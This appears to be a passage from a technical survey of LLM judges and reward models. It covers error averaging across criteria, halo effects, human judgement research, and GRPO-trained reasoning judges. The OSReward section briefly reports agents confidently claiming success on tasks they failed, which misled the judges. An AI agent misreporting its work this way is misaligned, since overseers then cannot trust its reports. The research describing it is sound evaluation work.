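A fixed formula is easier to inspect and correct. If a policy starts to write long, vague leaflets, the developer can see which criterion rewards them, change its weight and rescore the stored answers without calling the judge again. The formula also always gives the same reward for the same verdicts. But it applies a bad weight just as consistently, and it keeps the same weights even when a patient asks only about alcohol and has little use for a complete account of the side effects.

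A merging call can take such details into account, but it uses more compute, its decisions can vary between runs, and it may fall back on the general impression that separate threads were meant to prevent. Its explanation may also fail to show what determined the result, so a developer can't correct the call as directly as they could adjust a weight.

The choice between a program and a model call depends partly on what the developer can specify in advance. A wrong dose is unacceptable in any leaflet, so a program can reject every summary in which the accuracy thread finds one. The right balance between completeness and clarity depends more on the reader, so a model call could weigh the two in the remaining summaries.

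## When splitting a judgement reduces error

Every criterion score contains some error, and combining the scores also combines their errors. The expert gave summary B of the leaflet 3 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 4 for clarity. If the threads give it 4, 3 and 4, the average is still right, because the accuracy score is a point too high and the completeness score is a point too low. If they give it 4, 5 and 4, both of those scores are a point too high, so the average is two thirds of a point too high. The benefit of averaging criterion scores therefore depends on how often the threads' errors cancel.

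### Averaging the errors

Let $e_k$ be the error on criterion $k$, meaning the thread's score minus the correct one. Suppose that each error is zero on average over many answers and has variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two threads have correlation $r$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With $K$ criteria there are $K$ variances of $s^2$ and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$. Taking the mean divides the sum by $K$ and its variance by $K^2$:

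$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k\Big) = \frac{Ks^2 + K(K-1)\,r s^2}{K^2} = \frac{s^2\,[1+(K-1)r]}{K}.$$

The table gives the result for $s^2 = 1$.

| Correlation between errors | 1 criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 100 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.802 |

Five criteria with independent errors cut the variance by 80%, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, they cut it by only 16%. The formula is equivalent to $rs^2 + (1-r)s^2/K$. Adding criteria shrinks only the second term, so for any positive $r$ the variance can't fall below $rs^2$. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand criteria do no better than two with independent errors.

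Unequal weights reduce the benefit further. With the 3:1:1 weighting from the leaflet example, the variance is $0.44s^2$ if errors are independent, compared with $0.33s^2$ under equal weights, because the accuracy thread's errors dominate the total. The extra variance may be worth accepting if accuracy matters most.

The formula also assumes that the threads have no bias. If every thread scores half a point too high, the mean is also half a point too high, however many criteria there are. This does no harm if the bias is the same for every answer, since preferences and GRPO rewards depend only on differences between answers' scores. But a bias towards fluent answers can change which answer wins.

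Splitting a judgement reduces error variance only if the threads' combined score has a lower error variance than a single holistic judgement. Suppose the variance is 1 for each thread and 0.5 for the holistic judgement. The average of five threads then has a lower variance only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.375.

### Rules that need every verdict right

One wrong verdict changes an average only slightly, but it can fail a good answer if the answer must meet every criterion to pass. If ten verdicts are independent and each is right 95% of the time, all ten are right with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A leaflet summary that meets all ten criteria would therefore fail about 40% of the time. A summary with exactly one fault would pass only about 3% of the time, because the judge would have to miss the fault and get the other nine verdicts right. Noise therefore makes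 the rule far too strict. To reject only 5% of faultless summaries, the judge would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each criterion.

Correlation between errors makes them harder to average away, but it reduces the damage they do under a rule of this kind. If the ten verdicts were always right or wrong together, all ten would be right 95% of the time.

Repeating each verdict three times and taking the majority would raise its accuracy from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance that all ten verdicts are right to 93%, but only if the errors in the repeats are independent. A judge that misinterprets a criterion will probably do so all three times.

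### What repetition removes

The same formula describes self-consistency. Suppose a holistic judge's error has two parts: a persistent part with variance $p$, which is the same whenever the judge reads that answer, and sampling noise with variance $q$, which changes from run to run. The mean of $n$ runs has an error variance of

$$p + \frac{q}{n}.$$

This is the earlier result with $s^2 = p+q$, $r = p/(p+q)$ and $n$ in place of $K$. Equally weighted threads beat the same number of holistic repeats only if each thread is more accurate than a holistic call or the threads' errors are less correlated than the repeats'.

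Separate criteria might reduce error by making omissions and halo effects, in which one score influences another, less common. A holistic judge can overlook drug interactions in every sample, whereas a criterion that names them prompts the judge to check. Separate threads also limit halo effects, though a misreading of the drug leaflet can still affect every score. In the 2023 tests of Branch-Solve-Merge, separate criteria scored 3 points higher than repeated sampling.

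*LLM Judges as Raters* shows how little error repeated scoring can remove. In this audit, whose main hypotheses and analyses were registered before data collection, twelve LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, at least three times each, for a total between 0 and 1,000. After real differences between the essays and their topics were excluded, the scores had a variance of about 9,600. Noise between runs made up 1,877 of this, so even unlimited repetition would have removed less than a fifth. Most of the rest came from some judges being stricter than others (4,048) and from judges disagreeing about particular essays (3,471). These figures exclude any error that all twelve judges shared.

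The individual judges were nevertheless stable. The audit measures this with dependability, the share of variance in a judge's scores that reflects differences between essays rather than noise between runs. Nine judges reached 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. At least one judge gave identical scores every time at temperature 0, so all its noise came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

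This stability did not make the judges accurate. The audit also covered four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained human raters. The best LLM judge's error was smaller than the typical gap between the two raters on only one set. On the Brazilian essays, the strictest judge scored 189 points below the human reference on average and the most lenient scored 30 points above it. Averaging more runs would have measured those offsets more precisely but not reduced them.

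A small number of human scores reduced error more. In the audit, estimating each judge's offset from 100 human-scored essays and subtracting it reduced the average error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. Using only ten essays reduced it to 167. The remaining error includes disagreements that no constant correction can fix, and probably errors in the human scores, which came from online essay-correction platforms.

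### Halo in essay scores

The audit measured halo with a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty. The residuals are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge's residuals on two competencies rise and fall together, something beyond the essay's estimated quality is affecting both. A judge's residual halo is the mean correlation between its residuals over all pairs of competencies. It averaged 0.264 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

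In the main runs, each judge gave all five scores in one call. Six of the cheaper judges also scored 125 of the essays with a separate call for each competency. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This is direct evidence that scoring criteria separately can weaken the link between their scores.

As a rough estimate from the variance formula, the variance of the five-score mean would fall by about a quarter, from $0.45s^2$ to $0.33s^2$, if residual halo were the correlation between errors and each score's own error stayed the same. The halo figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened, since scores can become less correlated without coming closer to the human ones. The test was also exploratory, planned after the registered analyses. Replies were limited to 100 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning before the score, so results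 might differ for threads with a real chain of thought.

It is still unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than people do. In the registered comparison, trained raters of English essays had a pooled residual halo of 0.148, and the judges' average was 0.116 higher, just above the planned margin of 0.10. But the judges' figures came from Portuguese essays and a different set of traits.

A follow-up had the eleven judges that were still available score two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed:

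| Residual halo | First set of essays | Second set of essays |
|---|---|---|
| Median LLM judge | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Less halo-prone human rater | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| More halo-prone human rater | 0.47 | 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. But the same human raters had shown halo of only 0.00 to 0.26 in the first analysis, which fitted its model to the human scores alone. Their figures rose when the follow-up fitted one model to people and judges together. The estimates depend too much on the method to settle how judges compare with people, and the audit leaves that question open until someone registers and runs a comparison with the same essays and traits.

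### Errors that different judges share

When one judge keeps making the same mistakes, adding other models could help if they make different ones. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *OSReward*, using 1,019 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. People had labelled each run as a success or a failure, and 27 models that can read images and text then judged the runs. Running the same judge again at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the changes introduced roughly as many errors as they corrected. This noise still matters when each verdict becomes a training reward, and repeating the judgement can reduce it.

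Adding judges helped very little. A majority vote among three judges beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost. Pairs of top judges agreed with a kappa of about 0.71 and tended to fail on the same difficult runs. In a different setting, Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM verdicts repeated the most confident errors of a classifier that writes no reasoning 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

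In the agent study, two thirds of the judges' errors were accepting an unfinished task as complete. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while showing three final screenshots instead of five changed it by less than half a point. If an agent confidently claims success when it has failed, that claim can mislead every judge.

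Sun and colleagues also report that a method which accepted the correct verdict whenever any judge in the pool gave it would be 99% accurate. But a pool can score highly on this measure without containing a good judge. With only two possible verdicts, one judge that always answers "success" and one that always answers "failure" would together reach 100%.

They suggest that explicitly telling a judge to verify completion might help more than voting, but they leave this for later work. A separate criterion could help where repetition can't, because it would target the check that the judges neglect. It would need careful wording, because a judge given the question "Did the agent finish the task?" can still rely on the agent's closing claim. Asking whether the final screenshot shows the saved file would at least direct the judge to other evidence.

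### Research on human judges

Decision analysts have long used a procedure much like separate threads, in which the decision maker rates each option on one attribute at a time and a formula combines the ratings. According to *Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* (1992), a Virginia Tech thesis, a primary assumption behind this approach is that it is more reliable than holistic evaluation. Studies of human judgement give some idea of when the assumption holds.

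In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Thorndike (1920) described the halo effect in ratings of employees at two large industrial corporations. Scores for traits such as intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were highly and very evenly correlated. Some correlation is expected, since a reliable worker may well be industrious too, but real traits would probably not all correlate equally. Thorndike concluded that the raters had apparently formed a general impression of each person and let it influence every score. He also examined officers' ratings of men in the armed forces, in which even physique correlated at 0.31 with intelligence and 0.39 with leadership.

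Thorndike's raters were asked to score each trait separately, but they apparently couldn't judge one trait independently of the others. His result implies that splitting a judgement helps only if the rater can do this. Separate threads provide only part of that independence, because the model still reads the whole answer in each thread.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that people are good at choosing which information matters and coding it, but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A regression on the doctors' coded features did predict survival, although it had the advantage of weights fitted to the survival times.

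Dawes also compared human predictions with formulas that used the same variables. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcome. The correlation for the fitted weights comes from cases that were not used to set them.

| Outcome | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
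| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

A "model of the judges", a formula fitted to the judges' own past judgements, beat the judges every time. On average, formulas with random weights did about as well, provided each variable counted in the right direction. The judges' own weights therefore added little, which weakens the natural explanation that the model won by applying their policy more consistently than they did. Equal weights did better still, and they beat fitted weights in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. The faculty-ratings result is weaker than it looks, because the human figure covers only 23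 of the 111 students.

In most of these studies, the judges received ready-made numbers, such as test scores. The results therefore support combining scores by formula, but they don't show that people score each criterion better in isolation. A developer could follow Dawes's advice by having a model judge every criterion in one call and a program add up the verdicts.

His conditions are also fairly demanding:

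- Someone must choose relevant variables and know whether each should count for or against the outcome.
- A higher value on each variable must predict a better outcome whatever the values of the others. The clearly written wrong dose from the previous section breaks this condition.
- The variables must be on comparable scales before anyone adds them.
- The variables shouldn't have negative correlations with one another, or the choice of weights starts to matter much more.

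Two variables of equal variance, $X$ and $Y$, illustrate the last condition. If they are uncorrelated, the scores $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, so the two weightings mostly agree. If $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.50. Completeness and brevity are often negatively correlated, which makes equal weights riskier for a rubric that contains both.

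Distinct criteria also contribute more information than overlapping ones. If $K$ standardised variables each have correlation $c$ with the outcome and $r$ with one another, their sum has a correlation with the outcome of

$$\frac{Kc}{\sqrt{K+K(K-1)r}}.$$

The sum of three variables with $c = 0.3$ has a correlation of 0.52 with the outcome if the variables are uncorrelated, but only 0.37 if $r = 0.5$. Dawes uses the same expression for the variance of the sum to explain why equal weights must beat the average set of random weights. If a developer wants to fit the weights to data, Dawes advises having at least 15 to 20 observations per variable.

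Decomposition can also add random error. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives the random error of a combined probability estimate from the characteristics of its component assessments and compares it with the error of a direct estimate. Whether decomposition reduces random error therefore depends on the characteristics of the components.

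A simple case shows how this can go either way. To estimate the probability that a patient finishes a course of medicine, $P(F)$, one can first estimate the probability of side effects, $P(S)$, and the probability of finishing with and without them:

$$P(F) = P(S)\,P(F\mid S) + \big(1-P(S)\big)\,P(F\mid \text{no } S).$$

If the three estimates have small, independent errors with variance $v$, the variance of the result is approximately

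$$v\,\Big[P(S)^2 + \big(1-P(S)\big)^2 + \big(P(F\mid S)-P(F\mid \text{no } S)\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose half the patients have side effects, and 40% of those with side effects finish, compared with 80% of those without. If the direct estimate has the same variance $v$ as each component estimate, combining the components gives a variance of $0.66v$, about a third lower. If only 10% have side effects, and 10% of those with them finish, compared with 90% of those without, the combined variance is $1.46v$, so the direct estimate is better. Finishing now depends so strongly on side effects that a small error in estimating how common they are changes the result a lot.

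In *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) had business students estimate probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by decomposing the estimate around a related event. The decomposed estimates were more accurate and changed less when the students answered the questionnaire again. The researchers attribute the benefit to combining the answers mathematically, which reduces random error. Averaging several direct estimates, much like self-consistency in an LLM judge, might therefore have produced part of the same gain.

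Results from one kind of material may not hold for another. The US National Institutes of Health refused to switch to criterion-by-criterion ratings of research proposals because nobody had compared them with holistic ratings on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports two studies designed to fill that gap, using presentations at scientific conventions. Evidence from the kind of work under review is a reasonable requirement for LLM judges too. The clinicians and admissions committees in Dawes's work were poor at combining numbers, but a current language model may fail at a different step.

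## Training reward models to reason by criteria

Asking a model to judge by criteria works poorly if the model can't apply them, as with LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Developers can instead train the model to judge this way. Since preference labels rarely come with reasons, the model usually writes its own and gets a reward when it picks the right answer. Wang and colleagues also trained judges on experts' reasons.

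### The training loop

The model in training is now the judge itself. One round of training has four steps:

1. The judge reads a request and two answers with a known winner, and writes several judgements of them, each with its own reasoning and verdict.
2. A program gives each judgement a reward, for instance 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training algorithm, usually group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the others in the group.
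4. An update makes the judgements with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

If the $G$ judgements of one pair earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of judgement $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

When rewards are simply right or wrong, as in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), the advantages depend only on the share $q$ of judgements that are right:

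$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

Suppose summary B of the medicine leaflet is labelled the winner, and six of eight judgements pick it. Those six each get an advantage of 0.58, and the other two each get −1.73. Rewards of +1 and −1, which *Reward Reasoning Model* uses, give the same advantages because the division cancels the difference in scale.

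The update then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase the following objective, given here as in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of judgement $i$ under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single update, and the last term penalises the judge for diverging from a reference model.

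If all eight judgements reach the same verdict, the judge learns nothing from the pair. The standard deviation is then zero, so *OR Else* (2026) sets a small minimum for the divisor. When the judgements are nearly unanimous, dividing by the standard deviation gives the minority verdict a large weight. If only one of eight judgements is right, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 when half are right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some researchers therefore drop the division, although this gives less weight to hard cases that the model has only just begun to get right. Dividing is also risky when training judges, because a mislabelled pair can look just like a hard case. If seven sound judgements disagree with a wrong label and the eighth agrees with it, the update strongly favours the eighth.

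### What the reward leaves out

This reward depends only on the verdict. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives every token of a judgement the same advantage, as is common with GRPO. In the leaflet example, a judgement that finds the wrong dose in B and picks A gets an advantage of −1.73 on every token, including those in the sentence about the dose. A judgement that picks B because it is longer gets 0.58, the same as one that picks B after weighing all three criteria. CE-RM also rewards its lists of criteria, but it uses the same kind of label to do so.

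Separate threads make the problem worse. If the accuracy thread misses an error and the combined verdict is wrong, a single shared reward also penalises the clarity thread, even if its score was correct.

Developers usually add a penalty for the wrong format, since otherwise a judge can skip the reasoning. Jiao and colleagues subtract 100 for a malformed judgement and 10 for a wrong verdict. If five of eight judgements are right, two are wrong and one is malformed, their advantages are 0.46, 0.15 and −2.62 respectively, so training slightly reinforces even the wrong verdicts. With such a large penalty, the judge learns the format first. Without the format penalty, their judge took shortcuts such as writing very little before the verdict, and its average accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that RewardBench accuracy without a format penalty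 fell by 11.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter judge and 3.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Both studies also tried rewarding the judge for estimating how much better the winner was. This lowered scores by 1.4 to 1.7 points in Jiao and colleagues' study. Huang and colleagues found that a small weight on this reward raised their larger judge's score by 1.0 points and lowered the smaller one's by 0.8, while a larger weight lowered them by 14.7 and 7.0 points respectively. The benchmarks measure only whether the judge picks the winner, not how well it estimates the margin. Separate threads need to estimate margins because the aggregation step depends on whether an answer is slightly or much less accurate. Training on winners alone may therefore suit a judge that gives a single preference better than it suits threads whose scores a program will add up.

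The choice of algorithm mattered in *Think-J* too. A judge built on Llama 3 8B scored 84.1% on RewardBench when trained with GRPO, 84.0% with a related method, Reinforce++, and 73.2% with PPO, an older algorithm that trains an additional model to estimate the value of each step. The paper also reports a low PPO score for Qwen2.5-7B, but all five figures in that row match those for ordinary supervised training with reasoning, so one of the rows is probably a copying error.

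### Reasoning before the verdict

If training a judge to reason by criteria helps, the benefit could come from the reasoning alone, not the criteria. Huang and colleagues trained several kinds of judge from the same base models and preference data. Their own method, Think-J, first trains the judge to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 707 difficult and varied pairs, then applies reinforcement learning. The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench for judges that learned from HelpSteer2 preferences.

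| Judge | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, verdict only | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Prompted, reasoning first | 58.8 | 77.5 |
| Supervised, verdict only | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| Supervised, reasoning first | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Think-J | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Simply asking for reasoning lowered Llama's score by 10 points and left Qwen's unchanged. Think-J did best with both models, but its lead over the best judge without written reasoning was only 0.2 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the verdict-only judges learned by imitation while Think-J used reinforcement learning. On a second dataset, Think-J beat the scalar reward model by 1.4 points with Llama and 3.0 with Qwen.

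The results show no consistent pattern by question type here. On RewardBench's reasoning prompts, Llama's scalar model scored 91.8% and Think-J 77.8%. With Qwen, the scalar model scored 61.4% and Think-J 80.4%. These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that written reasoning always helps most on such prompts. *Reward Reasoning Model* does support that idea, since its 7-billion-parameter judge scored 90.0% on them, compared with 79.5% for the version that answers directly, although it scored 4.8 points lower on safety.

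The quality of a judge's initial reasoning affects its accuracy after training. When Huang and colleagues skipped the 707 examples, the Llama judge's accuracy after GRPO was 80.8% instead of 84.1%. *Reward Reasoning Model* needs no example judgements, but its base models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested the same three small Qwen 3 models with reasoning switched on and off. They showed each pair in both orders and compared reasoning with alternatives that used less or more computation. These are the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The last column gives the computation relative to one direct verdict.

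| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Several direct verdicts, combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3 |
| Direct verdict with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Reasoning, no rubric | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

Reasoning raised the average over the four categories by 10.5 points, compared with 4.9 for the rubric and 0.9 for repetition. For a small model that has learned to reason, thinking once evidently uses computation better than answering three times without thinking. Reasoning also made the verdicts more stable. The judge kept its verdict after the answers were swapped in 91.3% of cases when it reasoned and 83.4% when it didn't.

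The rubric did better on safety, probably because safety verdicts follow a policy that the judge can't work out by thinking harder. Jayarao and colleagues' safety rubrics spell out what a proper refusal contains and penalise refusals of harmless requests. But the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, so the choice of rubric may have shown the judge which kind of answer tends to win there. In SESSE, where the judge had to make that choice itself, safety questions sometimes made its judgments worse.

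The main comparison doesn't include a judge that both reasons and has a rubric, the setup closest to what a thread does. Results for judges with 4 billion parameters may also not hold for larger ones, which gained less from reasoning in *Multi-Crit*. Being too small also limits the benefit. In Jayarao and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy on reasoning prompts from 51.5% to 70.3%, but accuracy on hard chat and safety prompts stayed below 50%.

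### Several criteria in one chain

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models that state their criteria before judging, then apply them either one at a time or all in a single pass. The best-known trained judges use a single pass.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes principles for each case, critiques the answers against them and gives scores. The 27-billion-parameter version is built on Google's Gemma 2. To use more computation, DeepSeek-GRM samples several outputs in parallel, each with its own principles, and combines their scores by voting. Adding a second model, the meta RM, gives better results than plain voting.

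Each of these parallel samples covers several principles in one text, so the samples aren't separate threads for separate criteria. Voting over them is a form of self-consistency in which the criteria vary as well as the verdicts. Some of the gain may come from covering more principles and some from averaging out noise, and the voting results don't separate the two effects. An experiment could control for the first by fixing one list of principles and sampling only the critiques.

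The benefit was modest on hard questions with known answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* lists DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes at 63.6% on pairs of answers from three sets of knowledge, maths and science questions, compared with 61.5% for Gemma 2 without the training. The meta RM raised DeepSeek-GRM's score to 65.0%. The 7-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model reached 70.3% with one judgement per pair, though it started from a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

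*RM-R1* (2025) trains judges that write a rubric and a rationale in one chain. Training begins with about 9,000 examples of good reasoning and continues with reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs. According to the paper, sorting requests by type, training on the reasoning examples first, and reinforcement learning are all necessary. The rubric isn't one of the three, so this finding doesn't show how much the rubric contributes.

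*Reward Reasoning Model* trains its one-chain judges on about 420,000 preference pairs, of which 180,000 come mainly from questions with checkable answers. The judges that answer directly get the same five criteria in their prompt, so comparing the two kinds of judge isolates the effect of reasoning but doesn't measure the effect of the criteria.

In the same paper, the researchers examined how training on verdicts changed the judge's text by counting judgements with words typical of certain habits, such as "wait" for reconsidering. After training, the share with signs of reflection rose from 52.8% to 63.3%, and the share with signs of comparing options rose from 85.3% to 89.8%. The share with signs of breaking down the problem fell from 16.9% to 8.4%. Keywords are a crude measure, and breaking down a problem differs from separating criteria. Still, rewarding the verdict didn't lead this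 judge to divide up its work more.

### Choosing a few criteria and looking again

A chain of thought that covers many criteria can give each too little attention. Jiao and colleagues call this judgment diffusion, and built the Branch-and-Rethink model to avoid it. In the first turn, the model reads both answers, picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. In the second turn, it rereads the answers using those notes and chooses a winner. The prompt also ranks the criteria by type of task. When accuracy is critical, for instance, the order is correctness, method, then clarity.

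The chosen criteria share a context rather than having separate threads, and the second turn depends on the first. A mistaken suspicion in the notes can therefore influence the final verdict.

Jiao and colleagues trained two judges on a mixture of general, safety, maths and coding preferences, then trained reduced versions. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

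| Version | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Two turns, all criteria covered | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| Criteria chosen, but everything in one turn | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| First turn only | 80.0 | 81.7 |

Of the two-turn versions, the one that chooses its criteria scored 1.3 and 1.7 points higher than the one that covers all nine. Splitting the work into two turns added about a point. The one-turn version that chooses its criteria also beat the two-turn version that doesn't, so focusing on a few criteria seems to matter at least as much as a second turn. This is some of the best evidence that the handling of criteria has an effect beyond that of an extra pass, but it only compares a few criteria with all nine. It doesn't test using no criteria, or giving each criterion its own context.

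The differences are also small enough that random variation between training runs could explain part of them. Removing either HelpSteer3's general preferences or the Skywork set, which includes the safety examples, lowered the score by more, 2.0 to 2.3 points.

### Breadth and depth

Covering many criteria and examining one thoroughly may suit different tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, tested this with a model called Mix-GRM. They first had a language model break ordinary judgements into units, each consisting of a principle, a judgement on it and a verdict. From these units they built two kinds of training example:

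- For breadth, they sampled two judgements of the same pair, merged their units, and removed duplicates and the rarest principles.
- For depth, a model first solved the task itself, then judged the answers again on at most three principles in the light of its solution.

Mix-GRM writes either kind of reasoning as a single chain, so it has no separate threads when it judges. The researchers first trained it to imitate 9,000 examples, which used breadth for preference tasks (where people simply like one answer better) and depth for correctness tasks (where one answer is right). They then trained it with GRPO on another 21,000 pairs, rewarding only the verdict. For comparison, they also trained judges on ordinary reasoning, on breadth alone and on depth alone, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

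| Training examples | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After imitation, breadth helped with preferences and hurt correctness, and depth did the reverse. Length doesn't explain this trade-off, because the finished breadth judge wrote more than the depth judge (824 tokens per judgement against 702) and did much worse on correctness.

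In one example, a user asked a political question in Japanese and got a detailed answer in English and another in Japanese. The breadth judge noted the language, while the depth judge focused on the history and picked the English answer. In another example, the question was which chemical reaction was most likely. The depth judge worked out the reaction and picked the right answer, while the breadth judge picked a wrong answer that discussed more options.

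After GRPO, the trade-off largely disappeared: the depth judge matched the breadth judge on preferences and beat it by 6.2 points on correctness. The tie on preferences depends on RM-Bench, where depth led by 5.5 points, perhaps because judges score lower on that benchmark if they are swayed by style. Breadth still led on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RMB. The mixed judge did best on both preferences and correctness. For a developer who can train only a depth or a breadth judge, these results favour depth, even though the paper recommends breadth for preferences.

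Zhang and colleagues argue that Mix-GRM learned which kind of reasoning suits which task during reinforcement learning. It used the assigned kind for 73% of test cases after imitation and for 95% after GRPO, though the reward did not depend on the kind of reasoning. This is some evidence for their claim, but reinforcement learning often strengthens whatever a model already does most. A stronger test would be to start with the pairing reversed, using breadth for correctness. If GRPO then undid the reversal, the original pairing would have to come from the tasks.

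It is also unclear whether the gain from "depth" comes from thinking longer about a criterion. The depth judge solves the task before it judges, so part of the gain may come from having a solution to check the answers against. Jayarao and colleagues found that a reference answer raised their 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on reasoning prompts from 77.1% to 85.7% without any written reasoning. In a system with threads, the accuracy thread could solve the problem first while the tone thread stays short.

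Merging more judgements improved the breadth examples, as did keeping only the ten principles that recurred most often across four judgements. Frequent principles apparently help pick a winner, but they may still leave out requirements that experts consider essential, as ranking by repetition did for the legal rubrics.

### Separate modules and separate rewards

*DeCoRL*, by Gao, Liang and colleagues, is the closest of these designs to separate threads. Its nine modules read the same input but keep separate internal states. Some correspond to criteria, such as fact-checking and style. Others carry out a step of the work, such as breaking down the problem or doing calculations. Each module returns its result in a fixed format with a confidence value, and a composition step joins the results.

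The training addresses the problem of shared rewards. A separate reward model $S$ scores each module's output $o_i$ on its own. It also scores the combined output with and without that module, and the difference is the module's contribution. With $o_{1:k}$ for all $k$ outputs, $o_{-i}$ for all except $o_i$, and $x$ for the input, the reward is

$$R_i = \alpha\, S(o_i, x) + (1-\alpha)\,\big[S(o_{1:k}) - S(o_{-i})\big].$$

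Each module's reward combines the drop in the combined output's score when that module is removed with the score of the module's own output. Both parts start with a weight of 0.5. Suppose the combined output scores 0.9, and its score falls to 0.6 without the fact-checking module and to 0.88 without the style module. If each module's own output scores 0.8, the fact-checking module receives a reward of 0.55 and the style module receives 0.41. Gao and colleagues first train each module while the others stay fixed, and then train them all together.

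Measuring contributions this way has known weaknesses. If two modules both catch the wrong dose, removing either changes nothing, so neither gets credit. If both are essential, and removing either lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, each gets a contribution of 0.8, for a total of 1.6. But according to the paper, contributions can't add up to more than the combined score. The method also requires a reward model that is already reliable, whereas the other designs need only labels.

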